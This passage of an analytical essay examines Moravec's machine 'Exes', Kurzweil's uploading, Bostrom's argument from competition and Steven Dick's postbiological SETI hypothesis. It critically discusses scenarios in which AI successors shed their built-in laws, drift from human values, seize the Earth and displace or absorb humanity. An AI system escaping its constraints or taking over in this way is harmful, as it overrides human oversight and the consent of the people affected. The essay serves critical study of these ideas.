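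Then a competitor brings out a better drug and the parent company goes out of business, leaving the division running with no owner. Moravec described the division to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He called such a machine an Ex, short in this case for ex-company. His other Exes are ex-humans, the emigrants who gave up their legal standing, and they never had built-in laws.

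Moravec gives two reasons why the division's laws will "diminish in significance" even though nobody repeals them. A rule against poisoning customers doesn't apply on an asteroid that has no customers. The division also keeps redesigning itself, and no voters remain to check that the rule survives each redesign intact. Enforcement of human values ends at this point, roughly halfway through his story.

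He nevertheless expected many Exes to behave well, partly to protect their reputations. A human can keep track of about two hundred other people, but an Ex could remember the conduct of billions. An Ex that cheated would soon have no trading partners, and since Exes may live forever, it would go without them for a very long time.

This is a good argument for honesty between Exes, but a much weaker one for decent treatment of anyone who has nothing to trade. The old medicine division might keep every promise to its neighbours and still break up an inhabited moon for materials, and its reputation would suffer only if the neighbours cared about the inhabitants. Many human merchants dealt honestly with one another while trading in slaves.

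Moravec's other reason was that Exes would deliberately protect their characters. Each might divide its mind into a detailed design, which it revised constantly, and a constitution of general principles, which it rarely changed. An intelligence cannot foresee all the effects of changing its basic principles, so it has reason to keep those that have worked for a long time. He thought former companies would probably keep much of corporate law and former humans would stay decent, since he saw no reason for them to choose to become psychopaths.

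An Ex need not choose it, however. Moravec acknowledged that constitutions would change now and then, by accident or after long study, and that Exes would sometimes adopt parts of one another's. The versions that worked better would spread. He wrote that Darwinian selection "will remain the final arbiter", and that constitutions would become both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world.

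In 1989, Moravec's *After Life* predicted that culture would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots" once machines matched human minds, and would then advance by purely cultural means. By 1993 he thought that intelligent beings would design their own descendants, but that selection would still determine which designs survived, because no mind can foresee the behaviour of things more complicated than itself.

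Selection can act on even a small disadvantage. If half of all Exes had a constitution requiring them to leave Earth alone, and obeying it gave them one per cent fewer successors in each generation than the rest, only about one Ex in 23,000 would still have the rule after a thousand generations. If obeying it gave them one per cent more, nearly all would have it. Reluctance to amend a constitution slows the appearance of new versions but doesn't change which version becomes most common. Whether decency lasted would depend on how it affected the number of successors, and its human origin would make no difference.

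Moravec expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's tame economy. An entity that fell behind its neighbours there would probably be eaten, and its matter and useful thoughts put to work for someone else. He wrote that this fate "may be routine for humans who dally too long" on Earth before becoming Exes. He thought a few might escape beyond the solar system, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, and he compared them to graduates meeting company recruiters and to Faust taking bids for his soul.

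Moravec had been more hopeful in 1991 about the people who stayed on Earth. In *The Universal Robot* they keep the planet as a nature preserve, with subsidies from space, while the machines take the rest of the universe. *The Age of Robots* suggests extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but it places the defenders in the slower economy. By 1995 Moravec was telling Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the Earth for themselves and that he did not think humanity would last long. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

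An excerpt from a book Moravec was then writing, which accompanies Blair's interview, describes a bubble of machine intelligence that spreads through space as fast as any warning of it could travel. The bubble absorbs early Exes in their starships and "entire alien biospheres", and re-creates them inside itself as simulations. The inhabitants might go on living without noticing, and Moravec considered them safer there than before. By this account, a civilisation that astronomers were hoping to hear from could lose its world to another civilisation's mind children without its consent.

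### Successors as a new generation

Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines would bring about our demise. Moravec disagreed. He said the robots would be a continuation of humanity and "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before them.

This argument has some merit, because no generation gets to fix the values of the next. A couple from 1850 would deplore much about their descendants today if they could see them, but few people think the couple should therefore have stayed childless. If we accept that much change in values within a family, a critic of machine heirs has to explain how much is too much, or why such change is worse in machines.

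The comparison works less well for the disappearance of the parents. Adults grow old and die whether or not they have children, but in Moravec's story people disappear because the machines want the planet. A pensioned population would presumably have gone on having babies, and those killed or absorbed in the takeover would include young adults and their infants. Unlike an ordinary new generation, the machines would also replace every human generation that might have followed.

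Ordinary children are also built much like their parents. They get hungry and frightened and grow attached to the people who look after them, which probably limits how much human values can change in a century or two. But an Ex can redesign anything about itself, including whatever corresponds to attachment.

Moravec also tried to reassure Platt that the machines would be interested in us as their ancestors, as we are interested in the origins of life on Earth. He said they could reconstruct our whole civilisation as a simulation with little effort. But the machines could be interested in us without caring what happens to us, as biologists can study bacteria without caring about their welfare. The promise of resurrection also assumes that the simulated people would be the same people who had died.

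When Platt asked about people who did not want all this, Moravec said that he and those who thought like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that progress is inflicted on people just as natural evolution is. Within a few minutes he also said that the free market would leave everyone a choice. People would decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later whether to upgrade to one that learns. Each purchase would be voluntary, but a family that buys a robot to clean the bathroom agrees only to the cleaning, and at no point does anyone get to decide whether humanity should have a successor.

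Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and whose family fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. It is the harshest response to the book that Platt reports, and he gives no reasons for it. The remark is unfair as a comparison of Moravec with Hitler, because Moravec hated nobody, proposed no violence, and wanted to give every person alive a generous pension.

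A narrower objection is better supported. Ranking beings by ability and then treating the disappearance of the less able as progress is dangerous, because people who see it as progress have less reason to prevent it. Moravec sometimes ranks beings this way. In the manuscript that Platt saw, he refers to "Earth's small-minded biological natives". *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, says that we ought to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". This makes a being's claim to a place in the world depend on its usefulness, a standard that would exclude many people now living.

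Moravec's advice to bow out is a recommendation, though he could answer that he was describing something inevitable and trying to make it comfortable. The synopsis calls intelligent machines a near-term inevitability, barring cataclysms, but he told Platt that his projection was at least 50 per cent probable, which leaves room for other outcomes. He also thought that human lawmaking would decide how the succession went, at least on Earth. If laws can make the difference between a comfortable retirement and a disaster, they might also delay or prevent the succession.

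*Robot* still described the machines as children but expected less of them. In the synopsis Moravec writes that "some biological children can be convinced to care for elderly parents", and he hopes that people can likewise induce "tame" superintelligences to support them "for a while", given advance planning and diligent maintenance. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), which summarises the book, mentions that people might also become like pets or animals in a nature preserve. Moravec's theory of value inheritance applied to the tame machines and relied on conditioning modules and built-in laws, with voters to maintain them. He wrote that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences, those beyond our constraints. For them he proposed a reputation among equals and a constitution that selection would slowly rewrite, so he argued for inheritance on Earth but expected values to drift beyond it.

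## Merging with machines, 1988 to 2004

Moravec expected machines to outdo people at everything, and he did not want to be a spectator. He wrote in *After Life* that a very long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". *Mind Children* therefore described a second route to succession, in which people become machines instead of leaving machines as their heirs.

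Moravec rejected two easier options before concluding that the mind would have to leave the brain. Genetic engineers might improve the brain, but it would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and its neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. A surgeon might put a living brain into a robot body, but that would not make the brain any cleverer.

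### Replacing a brain layer by layer

In Moravec's operation, the patient is awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand containing microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon uses its measurements to write a program that imitates that layer. The program runs on a computer beside the table and receives the same inputs as the living cells. The surgeon and patient compare the two sets of outputs on a screen, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the outputs match almost perfectly.

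Then the patient tests the program. While she presses a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the layer's own signals and feed the program's output to the rest of her brain. When she lets go, the living tissue takes over again. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next one. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the patient opens her eyes in a robot body of her choice.

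In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec describes a version that replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. A brain of 100 billion neurons would need a billion replacements, which would take nearly 32 years at one per second, so the surgeon would have to work on many clumps at once.

The patient's answer when she presses the button depends on the signals that the program imitates, so if the imitation is good she will report no difference, whether or not the program has any experiences. The trial also lasts only moments, so a layer could pass it and still go wrong years later, for example when she is deciding whether to forgive her brother.

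### Kurzweil's willing software people

Moravec saw uploading as a way to keep up with the mind children. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made merging with machines central. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Steven Dick later drew on, follows a fictional woman called Molly through the twenty-first century. By 2029 she has implants that let her see, hear and touch things in virtual reality. Later her mind is scanned and restarted as software, one portion at a time, over about a decade. By 2099 she has no fixed body and is sure she is still Molly, because she remembers her life before, during and after the change. By then, software people far outnumber those who still think with neurons.

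Kurzweil (2000), in *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, describes how engineers might do this. They could freeze the brain of someone about to die and scan it in very thin slices. By about 2030, he expected, they could instead send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living brain to record every connection. He put the computing power of a brain at

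10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second,

and thought a $1,000 computer would reach it by 2020. This is 200 times Moravec's estimate of 1999. Moravec had asked how much computing would do the brain's work with efficient programs, while Kurzweil counted the connections themselves, which is closer to what a copy of a particular person would need.

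Merger seems to remove both of the worries that mind children raise. Moravec's robots needed conditioning modules to give them human values, but an upload should keep the values the person already had. If a woman loves her daughter before the operation, she should still love her afterwards, because the program reproduces whatever in her brain made her do so, even if no scientist understands it. She also makes the decision herself, since she holds the button. Kurzweil accordingly wrote that the rise of machine intelligence "is not an alien invasion", because it comes from within our own civilisation.

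By 2099 Molly has merged her mind with that of George, who began as her software assistant and was never human. Her values might have survived the scan, but George had no human brain to scan, so his must have come from somewhere else. Molly finds him wiser and gentler than the people she works with. Kurzweil never explains how George became so, and assumes in him the good values that Moravec had tried to engineer.

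### Is the copy the same person?

Some people accept that the program would behave exactly like the patient but still think the patient has died. Moravec calls this view body identity, because it ties a person to particular matter. He prefers pattern identity, the view that a person is the process going on in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compares a person to a sentence he is typing, which remains the same message as it passes through a keyboard and wires and ends up in many printed books.

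Moravec accepts that two running copies of a person, unlike printed sentences, begin to differ at once. He imagines a machine that takes a man apart and sends his pattern to two receivers, each of which rebuilds him. If someone kills one copy immediately, Moravec says, the man survives in the other, who can still do everything the dead copy might have done. But if both copies live for a year before the killing, he considers it the murder of a unique human being.

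Kurzweil was less sure. He compared his identity to the pattern that water makes as it rushes around a rock. The pattern can last for years, while the water changes in milliseconds. But he also imagined that technicians scanned him in his sleep, started up a copy, and cheerfully told him in the morning that they no longer needed his old body and brain. He wrote that he would wish the new Ray well but conclude that the copy is "not me, because I'm still here".

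This is a serious problem for pattern identity, because the copying worked perfectly, yet the man in the bed still seems to have everything to lose. Moravec would reply that little is lost if the copy is recent, and that terror at the prospect is an "evolutionary hangover" from when each person had only one body. But this explains where the fear came from without showing that it is mistaken.

Gradual replacement avoids the scene in the bedroom only because the surgeon discards the old cells, so there are never two complete people at once. If a colleague kept those cells alive and reassembled them in their original order, a second patient would wake up with a living brain, the same memories and a strong claim to be the person who came in for the operation.

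The dispute over identity matters more to whether the patient consented than to whether her values survive. A copy who isn't the patient would still love the same daughter. But the patient agreed only to a change of body, and if body identity is correct, she died and left behind a copy with her values. The philosopher Susan Schneider later raised a similar objection to merging with machines.

### What happens to an upload's values

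If the operation works and the patient survives it, she has a control marked "speed" that she can turn up to think a thousand times faster. Moravec points out that she could then read a whole book of etiquette during an awkward pause, but she would also be extremely bored. He therefore expects one of her first changes to her own program to be delaying the onset of boredom. Next, he expects her to enlarge her memory, since a month of events would feel to her like most of a century.

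After that she starts trading memories. She can't hold all of civilisation's knowledge, and other people will often have better skills than hers, so Moravec thinks the incentive to replace her own would be "overwhelming". A cellist might trade away her memories of old rehearsals, an hour at a time, for skills such as a lawyer's command of contracts, until she knew only that she used to play. In the long run, Moravec writes, people would remember mostly other people's experiences, and life, death and identity would "lose their present meaning".

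Moravec accepted this because, as he wrote in *Mind Children*, any mind that wants immortality "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside", whether it began as a human being or as a machine. The scan therefore records only a starting point. The cellist approves each exchange, but by the thousandth she is no longer much like the woman who walked into the hospital, and nobody can ask her earlier self what she thinks of the result.

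### Those who refuse

Kurzweil's book calls the people who stay behind MOSHs, for "mostly original substrate humans". The software people speak of them with respect, but their safety depends on special legislation that others could repeal. They are hard to find by 2099. People without implants can't meaningfully join conversations with those who have them, and anyone who does serious work has become software.

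Moravec, who wanted converts to leave Earth, thought voters might let each of them keep one copy at home, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". The copy would no doubt say it was happy on Earth, but this would not show that it had agreed to stay, because someone would have given it that preference before it could be asked.

Competition can also pressure people to upload without anyone threatening them. An accountant may not want to upload, but once two of her colleagues have done it and can finish a year's audits in a morning, her firm has no more work for her at her old speed. Each person who uploads makes it harder for the rest to refuse, so everyone may end up uploading even though most would have preferred that nobody did.

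A defender of merger could say that people learn to read or drive in the same way, and that few of them complain of coercion. The comparison is partly reasonable, because pressure from circumstances does not always make a choice invalid, and a pension like the one Moravec proposed would let the accountant refuse without going hungry. But uploading is harder to undo than learning to drive. She could give up her car, but an upload can't return to a brain that has been discarded. Kurzweil's software people can't easily end their lives either. Regulations require them to keep at least three recent backup copies, one of them held by the authorities, and a political movement is campaigning for the right to destroy every copy.

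Kurzweil ended his article by saying that "there's no turning back" and no slowing down. If he is right, people who merge with machines are in the same position as Moravec's robot buyers, who chose each purchase without ever choosing to have machines succeed them.

### Bostrom's argument from competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution". He supposed, for the sake of argument, that uploading works and that people enter it freely, and asked what competition would do to them afterwards. He argued that evolution may not go on producing things worth having, and that the common belief that it will, because it has so far led to creatures with art and friendship, is only a hope. People enjoy music, jokes, games and idle conversation because such tastes helped their ancestors to reproduce, or at least did not hinder them much. Among uploads,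 who can copy themselves as fast as they can obtain hardware, the same tastes might be a handicap.

He described two ways this could end badly. In one, uploads work all the time and have no fun, because those who want leisure produce less and make fewer copies of themselves. In the other, uploads hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs that do it better. Eventually the economy consists of efficient modules trading with one another, and it would look very advanced from outside, though perhaps nobody in it would be conscious.

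As among Moravec's Exes, a small advantage would be enough for one group of uploads to eventually far outgrow another. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources. The first keeps its leisure and grows by 1 per cent a year, while the second gives up leisure and grows by 2 per cent. After t years the second is (1.02/1.01)ᵗ times as large as the first.

| Years | Group with leisure | Group without leisure | Ratio | Leisured share of the total |
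|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 350 | 33 | 1,023 | 31 | 3% |
| 700 | 1,059 | 1,047,000 | about 990 | 0.1% |

Nobody has robbed or forced anyone. If the uploads ran a thousand times faster than people and their economy sped up to match, the 700 years would take about eight months. If an astronomer later found the two groups' solar collectors, almost all of them would have been built by the second group.

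The example assumes that giving up leisure raises growth, that both rates stay constant, and that members pass their way of life on to their copies. If rest makes minds more inventive, or if workers keep retiring into the other group, the gap will be smaller or may disappear. Bostrom also considered whether art and wit might survive as displays of ability, much as a peacock's tail advertises health, but he doubted that uploads would need them if they could prove their quality more directly. Competition would favor Moravec's first adjustment to himself, a weaker sense of boredom.

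The leisured group has also grown a thousandfold, and Bostrom distinguished between losing a share of the total and disappearing. If property is secure, the group's members might be content with their 0.1 per cent. But such growth can't last. At 2 per cent a year, a group that started with a single atom would need more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 9,300 years. Long before then, the large group could grow only by taking from others, and the small group would depend on the large one's restraint.

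Bostrom proposed that a common authority change what competition rewards by taxing those who had given up everything worthwhile and subsidising those who had not. In the example, an annual transfer of about half a per cent of the working group's resources would keep the two groups equal, with both growing at 1.5 per cent a year. The authority would have to cover everyone, because if a band of untaxed workers escaped with a thousandth of the taxed population's resources and kept growing at 2 per cent a year, it would catch up in about 1,400 years.

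For this reason Bostrom thought that only a singleton could do this. He uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that no rival can defy, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. Barrow and Tipler had argued that no civilisation could stop a private citizen from launching a cheap probe, and if they were right, a singleton would have to exist before such probes did. It would also need to hold the right values for as long as competition remained a threat, and no rival could correct it if it went wrong.

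## How Steven Dick brought the idea into SETI in 2003

A year before Bostrom published his essay, Steven Dick applied the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil to the whole universe. Dick, an astronomer and historian of science, had been the official historian of NASA's SETI programme until Congress cancelled it in 1993. He presented his hypothesis at a SETI symposium in New Jersey in April 2002 and published it in 2003 as "Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI". Dick and Lupisella (2009) reprinted the paper in *Cosmos and Culture* as "Bringing Culture to Cosmos".

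Dick thought SETI researchers had not followed their own reasoning through. They often concluded that extraterrestrials must be much older than humanity, yet still pictured them as more advanced versions of ourselves. He urged them to think like Olaf Stapledon, the British philosopher whose novels *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937) follow the evolution of minds and societies over cosmic timescales.

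Dick's argument has three premises: the oldest civilisations are billions of years old, technological civilisations can last much longer than a century, and cultural change eventually overtakes biological change and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

### Ages and lifetimes

Dick took the age of the universe as 13.7 billion years. He assumed that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, with enough heavy elements around them to make rocky planets, and that intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth. The oldest civilisations would now be

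12.5 − 5 = 7.5 billion years old.

He compared this with estimates of 1.7 billion years by Ray Norris, 3.7 billion by Mario Livio and six to eight billion by Nikolai Kardashev. Dick concluded that the maximum age of an extraterrestrial civilisation is between 1.7 and 8 billion years.

The range mixes different quantities, because Norris's figure is a median age, not a maximum. Correcting this would only raise the lower end. The argument would also hold if intelligence usually took nine billion years to evolve instead of five, because the oldest civilisations would still be 3.5 billion years old.

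A civilisation born that long ago may have died out since. Humanity shows only that L, the lifetime of a technological civilisation, can be at least 100 years. Dick reported that Sagan and Drake generally assumed about a million years and that even some pessimists allowed 10,000. He wrote that an impact bad enough to bring down civilisation might occur every 300,000 years, and an extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions. A civilisation that learned to prevent such disasters, or moved a self-sufficient part of itself into space, might last for billions of years. He also thought that some part of civilisation would probably survive a nuclear war.

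His list of hazards doesn't include a civilisation's own machines, which could kill their makers without shortening L.

### The Intelligence Principle

The third premise depends on an account of where culture is heading, and Dick admitted that nobody had one. He reviewed sociobiology, which looks for the biological basis of social behaviour; models in which genes and culture evolve together; and memetics, which treats ideas as copying themselves much as genes do. He found that none was an accepted theory or could predict even our own future, so he extrapolated from current trends, guided by a rule of his own.

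Dick argued that the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He called this the Intelligence Principle. In support, he noted that people, groups and societies gain advantages from knowing more, and that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other hominids through greater intelligence. He expected artificial intelligence to matter more than any other technology. Genetic engineering might also make people more intelligent, but the structure of the human brain limits how far it can go.

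The support for the principle shows that intelligence is often useful, but not that it drives everything else. Ideas and habits may also spread through a culture without benefiting the people who adopt them. According to Dick and Lupisella, the psychologist Susan Blackmore warns in her chapter of *Cosmos and Culture* that the blind copying of memes can be extremely destructive and might even cause extinction.

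It is also unclear whose intelligence improves. A mathematician does not become cleverer by building a machine that proves better theorems than she does. Her society becomes more intelligent only if the machine counts as a member. Dick assumes from the start that it does, whether or not it has anything in common with the people who built it.

The Intelligence Principle does not predict which values persist. Suppose two societies build machines that double their knowledge every decade. One society's machines also care for the old and sick, while the other's clear the hospitals to make room for laboratories. Both societies satisfy the principle. The only goal it leads us to expect in a successor is more knowledge and intelligence, and many makers would want their heirs to care about other things too.

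### Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler as evidence

Dick offered AI as a striking example of the principle. After Butler's letter and MacGowan and Ordway's warning, he turned to the futurists and quoted Moravec's *Mind Children* at length, including a passage about a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and another about machines "in whom we can take pride" when they call themselves our descendants. He described Kurzweil's future as a takeover too, though one that people bring about willingly by uploading themselves. He also cited Tipler's prediction, in the 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality*, that people would be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human being in about thirty years. He noted that Tipler did not necessarily foresee a takeover and expected such machines to improve our well-being.

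The three men describe different futures. In the first, machines usurp humanity, in the second, people become machines, and in the third, people may live better with machines. Dick did not choose between them. He needed only their agreement that machines would soon match human intelligence, from which he inferred that a civilisation might become postbiological within a few hundred or a few thousand years of inventing computers. Tipler's forecast only partly supports this inference, because people can benefit from machines and still be biological.

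These forecasts are also not independent observations. Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated from the falling price of computing power, so if one was wrong to rely on that trend, the other probably was too. All three forecasts also concern the same planet. Dick acknowledged that philosophers such as John Searle disputed whether machines could equal human minds, but he expected the case for such machines to grow stronger with the time available. Even a billion years would help engineers only if such machines are possible.

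Dick also discussed Tipler's argument that the absence of probes shows that humanity is alone. He admired the long-term reasoning but rejected the conclusion. He argued that if extraterrestrials exist, machines may have become the leading intelligence in the universe. He offered this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, since we can't assume that such machines would share biological explorers' motives for visiting us.

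### "Our artificial progeny"

Dick's paper includes Moravec's idea that machines will usurp humans, but it mentions none of the taxes, built-in laws and constitutions that Moravec had described as safeguards. The only laws for robots in the paper are Asimov's, which Dick discusses as fiction. Dick quotes Moravec's remark that a population of "unfettered mind children" is unimaginable, but he does not indicate that Moravec had spent years designing such restraints.

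The omission left SETI researchers with an incomplete account of how machines come to succeed their makers. Readers who knew Moravec's work only through Dick would know that machines might usurp us and that we might be proud of them, but not that Moravec thought a comfortable outcome for people would take a great deal of law and engineering. The omission hardly affects Dick's estimate of what extraterrestrial intelligence exists, because Moravec expected these safeguards to weaken once machines left Earth.

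Dick also borrowed Moravec's term "artificial progeny". In an earlier paper he had written of an "interstellar humanity" spreading through space. He now wrote that this idea remains valid in a postbiological universe "if we expand our definition of 'humanity' to our artificial progeny". Dick thus counted as part of humanity the same progeny that Moravec had described as usurping the human race. By this definition, humanity would survive whatever they did to biological humans.

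Dick's definition settles only what to call the travellers. Widening a definition in this way is harmless if everyone remembers what it is for. If settlers drove out an island's inhabitants and took over the island's name, a historian could truthfully write that islanders had lived there for a thousand years, but this would not comfort the people who were driven out. Whether the travellers have kept anything that people valued likewise depends on facts about them, and the only such fact in the paper is that they inherited knowledge.

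### One civilisation in a million

Dick set out the consequences for SETI in a table based on the typical value of L, which he now counted from the start of the computer age.

| L in years | Typical civilisation | Effect on SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but close to our level, so radio and optical searches could work |
| 100 to 1,000 | Part machine, part biological (cyborg) | Searches need a mixture of methods |
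| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Advanced AI predominates, and direct contact by radio or light is unlikely |

The boundaries come from the forecasts for Earth. If civilisations usually lasted less than a few hundred years, most would die out before they could build their machines. Dick is less exact in the text than in the table, and allows that the biological stage might last a few thousand years.

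He then estimated how rare biological civilisations are. They last about a thousand years, he reasoned, in a universe where intelligence has had about a billion years to develop, so

1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 / 1,000,000,

and only one civilisation in a million is biological.

The division correctly gives the share of civilisations that are biological at any moment if they arise at a steady rate, all turn into machines after a thousand years, and all last a billion years in total. This share is inversely proportional to the total lifetime. With the million years that Sagan and Drake generally assumed, one civilisation in a thousand would be biological, and with the pessimists' 10,000 years, one in ten.

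Machine civilisations would far outnumber biological ones at any given time, even if most civilisations died early. If ninety-nine in a hundred died at the end of their biological stage and the other lasted a billion years as machines, there would be 1,000 years of biological civilisation for every ten million years of machine civilisation. About one in 10,000 of the civilisations existing at a given time would then be biological.

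The estimate is much more sensitive to how many civilisations choose to stay biological. If one in a hundred did so and lasted as long as the rest, about 1% of civilisations would be biological, which is ten thousand times Dick's figure of one in a million. Machines would still be the majority, which is all Dick's definition of a postbiological universe requires. But his figure holds only if almost no civilisation capable of surviving for a billion years decides against being succeeded by machines.

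### Why so few would refuse

Dick wrote that any society that could increase its intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". He reasoned that a society that did not would end up with inferior knowledge, and that its culture might disappear in competition with forces such as AI.

This describes pressure, like the competition that might push reluctant people into uploading, and it weakens any claim that the makers freely chose their successors. Two countries might each build machines that neither wanted, because each feared that the other would. If they trusted each other, the danger would end, unless a civilization from another star arrived.

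Building the machines might not remove the danger either. A cleverer machine makes a country safer only if it acts in that country's interests. Dick himself wrote that *Homo sapiens* came to dominate the planet by outcompeting less intelligent hominids, and that the same would hold true in cultural evolution. By that precedent, a species that builds machines more intelligent than itself risks being displaced by them, as the Neanderthals were by *Homo sapiens*.

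Dick thought that Moravec and Kurzweil might have underestimated "the moral and ethical brakes on technological inertia", and remarked that the American controversy over abortion would be minor compared with one over replacing the human species. He cited the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had argued in 2002 for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replied that such objections do not account for cultural evolution and may lose their force in the long run as the Intelligence Principle takes effect.

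But a moral taboo against building one's own replacement would also be a product of cultural evolution, just as computers are, and a society might teach it to its children for as long as it taught them arithmetic. Dick can set the taboo aside only by assuming that intelligence is the stronger force, which the principle was supposed to establish.

Long timescales offer him a better argument, and it does not need the principle. Suppose that a civilisation bans such machines and that the ban has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any century. The chance that it still holds after a million years is

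0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

which is effectively zero. If the risk were only one in 10,000 per century, the ban would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, but almost none of lasting a billion. The ban has to hold every time, while the machines may need only one opportunity. This assumes that the risk stays constant and that nobody can undo a failure, and a civilisation with a thousand centuries of practice might have become very good at enforcement.

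If most civilisations become postbiological this way, the change is hard to call voluntary, because a dozen people in one laboratory could bring it about after 100,000 years of restraint.

### What the machines would want

Dick wrote that immortal postbiologicals would be capable of good or evil on a scale far beyond ours, and that they might have darker purposes "through the programming of its parent biologicals or through its own evolution". As an example of harmful programming, he cited Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, in which near-sentient machines are programmed to seek out and destroy life. He added Brin's observation that such machines would explain uncomfortably well why we have found no sign of other civilizations.

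Dick gives another fictional example of a disastrous machine, HAL, the computer that harms its human crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but he mentions HAL mainly to complain that its creator, Arthur C. Clarke, gave AI too small a part in the universe.

Dick expected postbiologicals to go on evolving culturally, because nothing in the universe remains static, and thought they might eventually acquire powers that we associate with gods. Any values they began with would have to survive those changes, and he proposed no way of preserving them. The complexity theorist James Gardner addressed the problem in another chapter of *Cosmos and Culture*. According to Dick and Lupisella's summary, Gardner suggested that people might deliberately spread a worldview that would help make the future benign for humans, who would probably no longer be the dominant force in it.

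Dick used the Intelligence Principle to predict how the machines would behave towards us. He reasoned that because they want knowledge, they would have little interest in talking to beings as primitive as we are, but would be keen to study us and might listen to anything we sent. He therefore argued that astronomers should try to intercept messages between machines, search away from planets as well as around them, and consider how to write for a non-biological reader. He warned that the differences between our minds and theirs might make communication impossible.

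This reasoning wrongly infers what every machine wants from a claim about what makes cultures change. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but a fox hunts because it wants food. Likewise, machines might belong to a culture that had prospered through its intelligence, yet spend their time on music, worship or feuds with their neighbours.

### From conference talk to popular science

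Dick acknowledged that others had raised the subject before him. Besides MacGowan and Ordway, he named the physicist Paul Davies, for *Are We Alone?* (1995), and the astronomer Seth Shostak, for *Sharing the Universe* (1998). Shostak had suggested that intelligent machines might travel between the stars and stop at dense clouds of gas as if at oases, so astronomers should sometimes point their telescopes at these clouds. Dick thought that these writers had not followed the idea to its logical conclusion. He added the argument from cultural evolution, citing Moravec and Kurzweil in support.

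Dick's 2002 talk drew an immediate response from Allen Tough, a futurist at the University of Toronto. Tough's *Post-biological Implications for SETI* (2002) called for society's support for SETI to triple at once and urged SETI scientists to study leading thinkers about the far future of AI and robotics. His reading list included Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Dick himself, but also the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued two years earlier that some of this research was too dangerous to pursue.

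Unlike Dick, Tough told SETI scientists directly to think about the likely goals, values and ethics of superintelligent machines. He then asked how much help, and what kinds, the machines give to young civilisations like ours. He expected their probes to assist such civilisations and teach them new ideas and values. He offered no argument that the machines would be benevolent, though he recommended preparing for the "potential chaos and conflict" that contact might cause. Tough was mainly interested in what the machines could do for us, and did not ask what had become of the people who built them.

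Dick continued to promote the idea in a congress paper, *The Postbiological Universe* (Dick, 2006). In the abstract, he invited SETI scientists, social scientists and AI experts to weigh the idea's strengths and weaknesses. The only AI expert he named was Moravec, whose predictions were already part of the evidence for it.

Dick's 2003 paper ended by calling a postbiological universe a real possibility, "perhaps amounting to probability". He went further in a *New Scientist* article, *Don't expect ET to be like us* (Dick, 2008), saying that it "seems inevitable" that we live in one. He also conceded there that the argument lacked deductive rigour, and listed four objections to its assumptions: that intelligence is the main driver of culture, that machines can equal human minds, that cultural evolution makes long-term progress, and that postbiologicals do not themselves go on evolving culturally.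 He had rejected the last of these assumptions in 2003. None of the objections is about the machines' values or their makers' consent.

Popular accounts left out most of the doubts. Universe Today's *Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?* reported that tools will eventually lead to an AI that "outstrips its makers", and presented biological life as perhaps a single step towards an inevitable technological existence. It kept the warning that we may be unable to communicate with such machines, but omitted the ethical restraints and the darker purposes. The introduction to *Cosmos and Culture*, which Dick co-wrote in 2009, more cautiously describes the postbiological universe as "one specific scenario" that results from taking culture seriously.

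### Denning's criticism

Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto, wrote the paper numbered directly after Dick's at the 2006 congress. *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (Denning, 2006) examined how SETI scientists use human history. She observed that they extrapolate further than historians and anthropologists do, and are more willing to assume that physical, biological and social change work in similar ways. To an anthropologist, the fact that one thing led to another on Earth means at most that it might happen again if a long list of conditions were met.

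Her oldest example is the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 took dark spots on Jupiter to be clouds. He inferred rain from the clouds, then plants, then animals, and eventually rational beings on other planets who build houses, fight wars and practise astronomy. He admitted that one false step about the planets would invalidate his whole argument, but he did not worry about his assumptions about culture. Dick reasoned from stars to intelligence, then to computers and finally to machine successors. He worried far more than Huygens did about the cultural steps, and admitted that he had no theory to support them.

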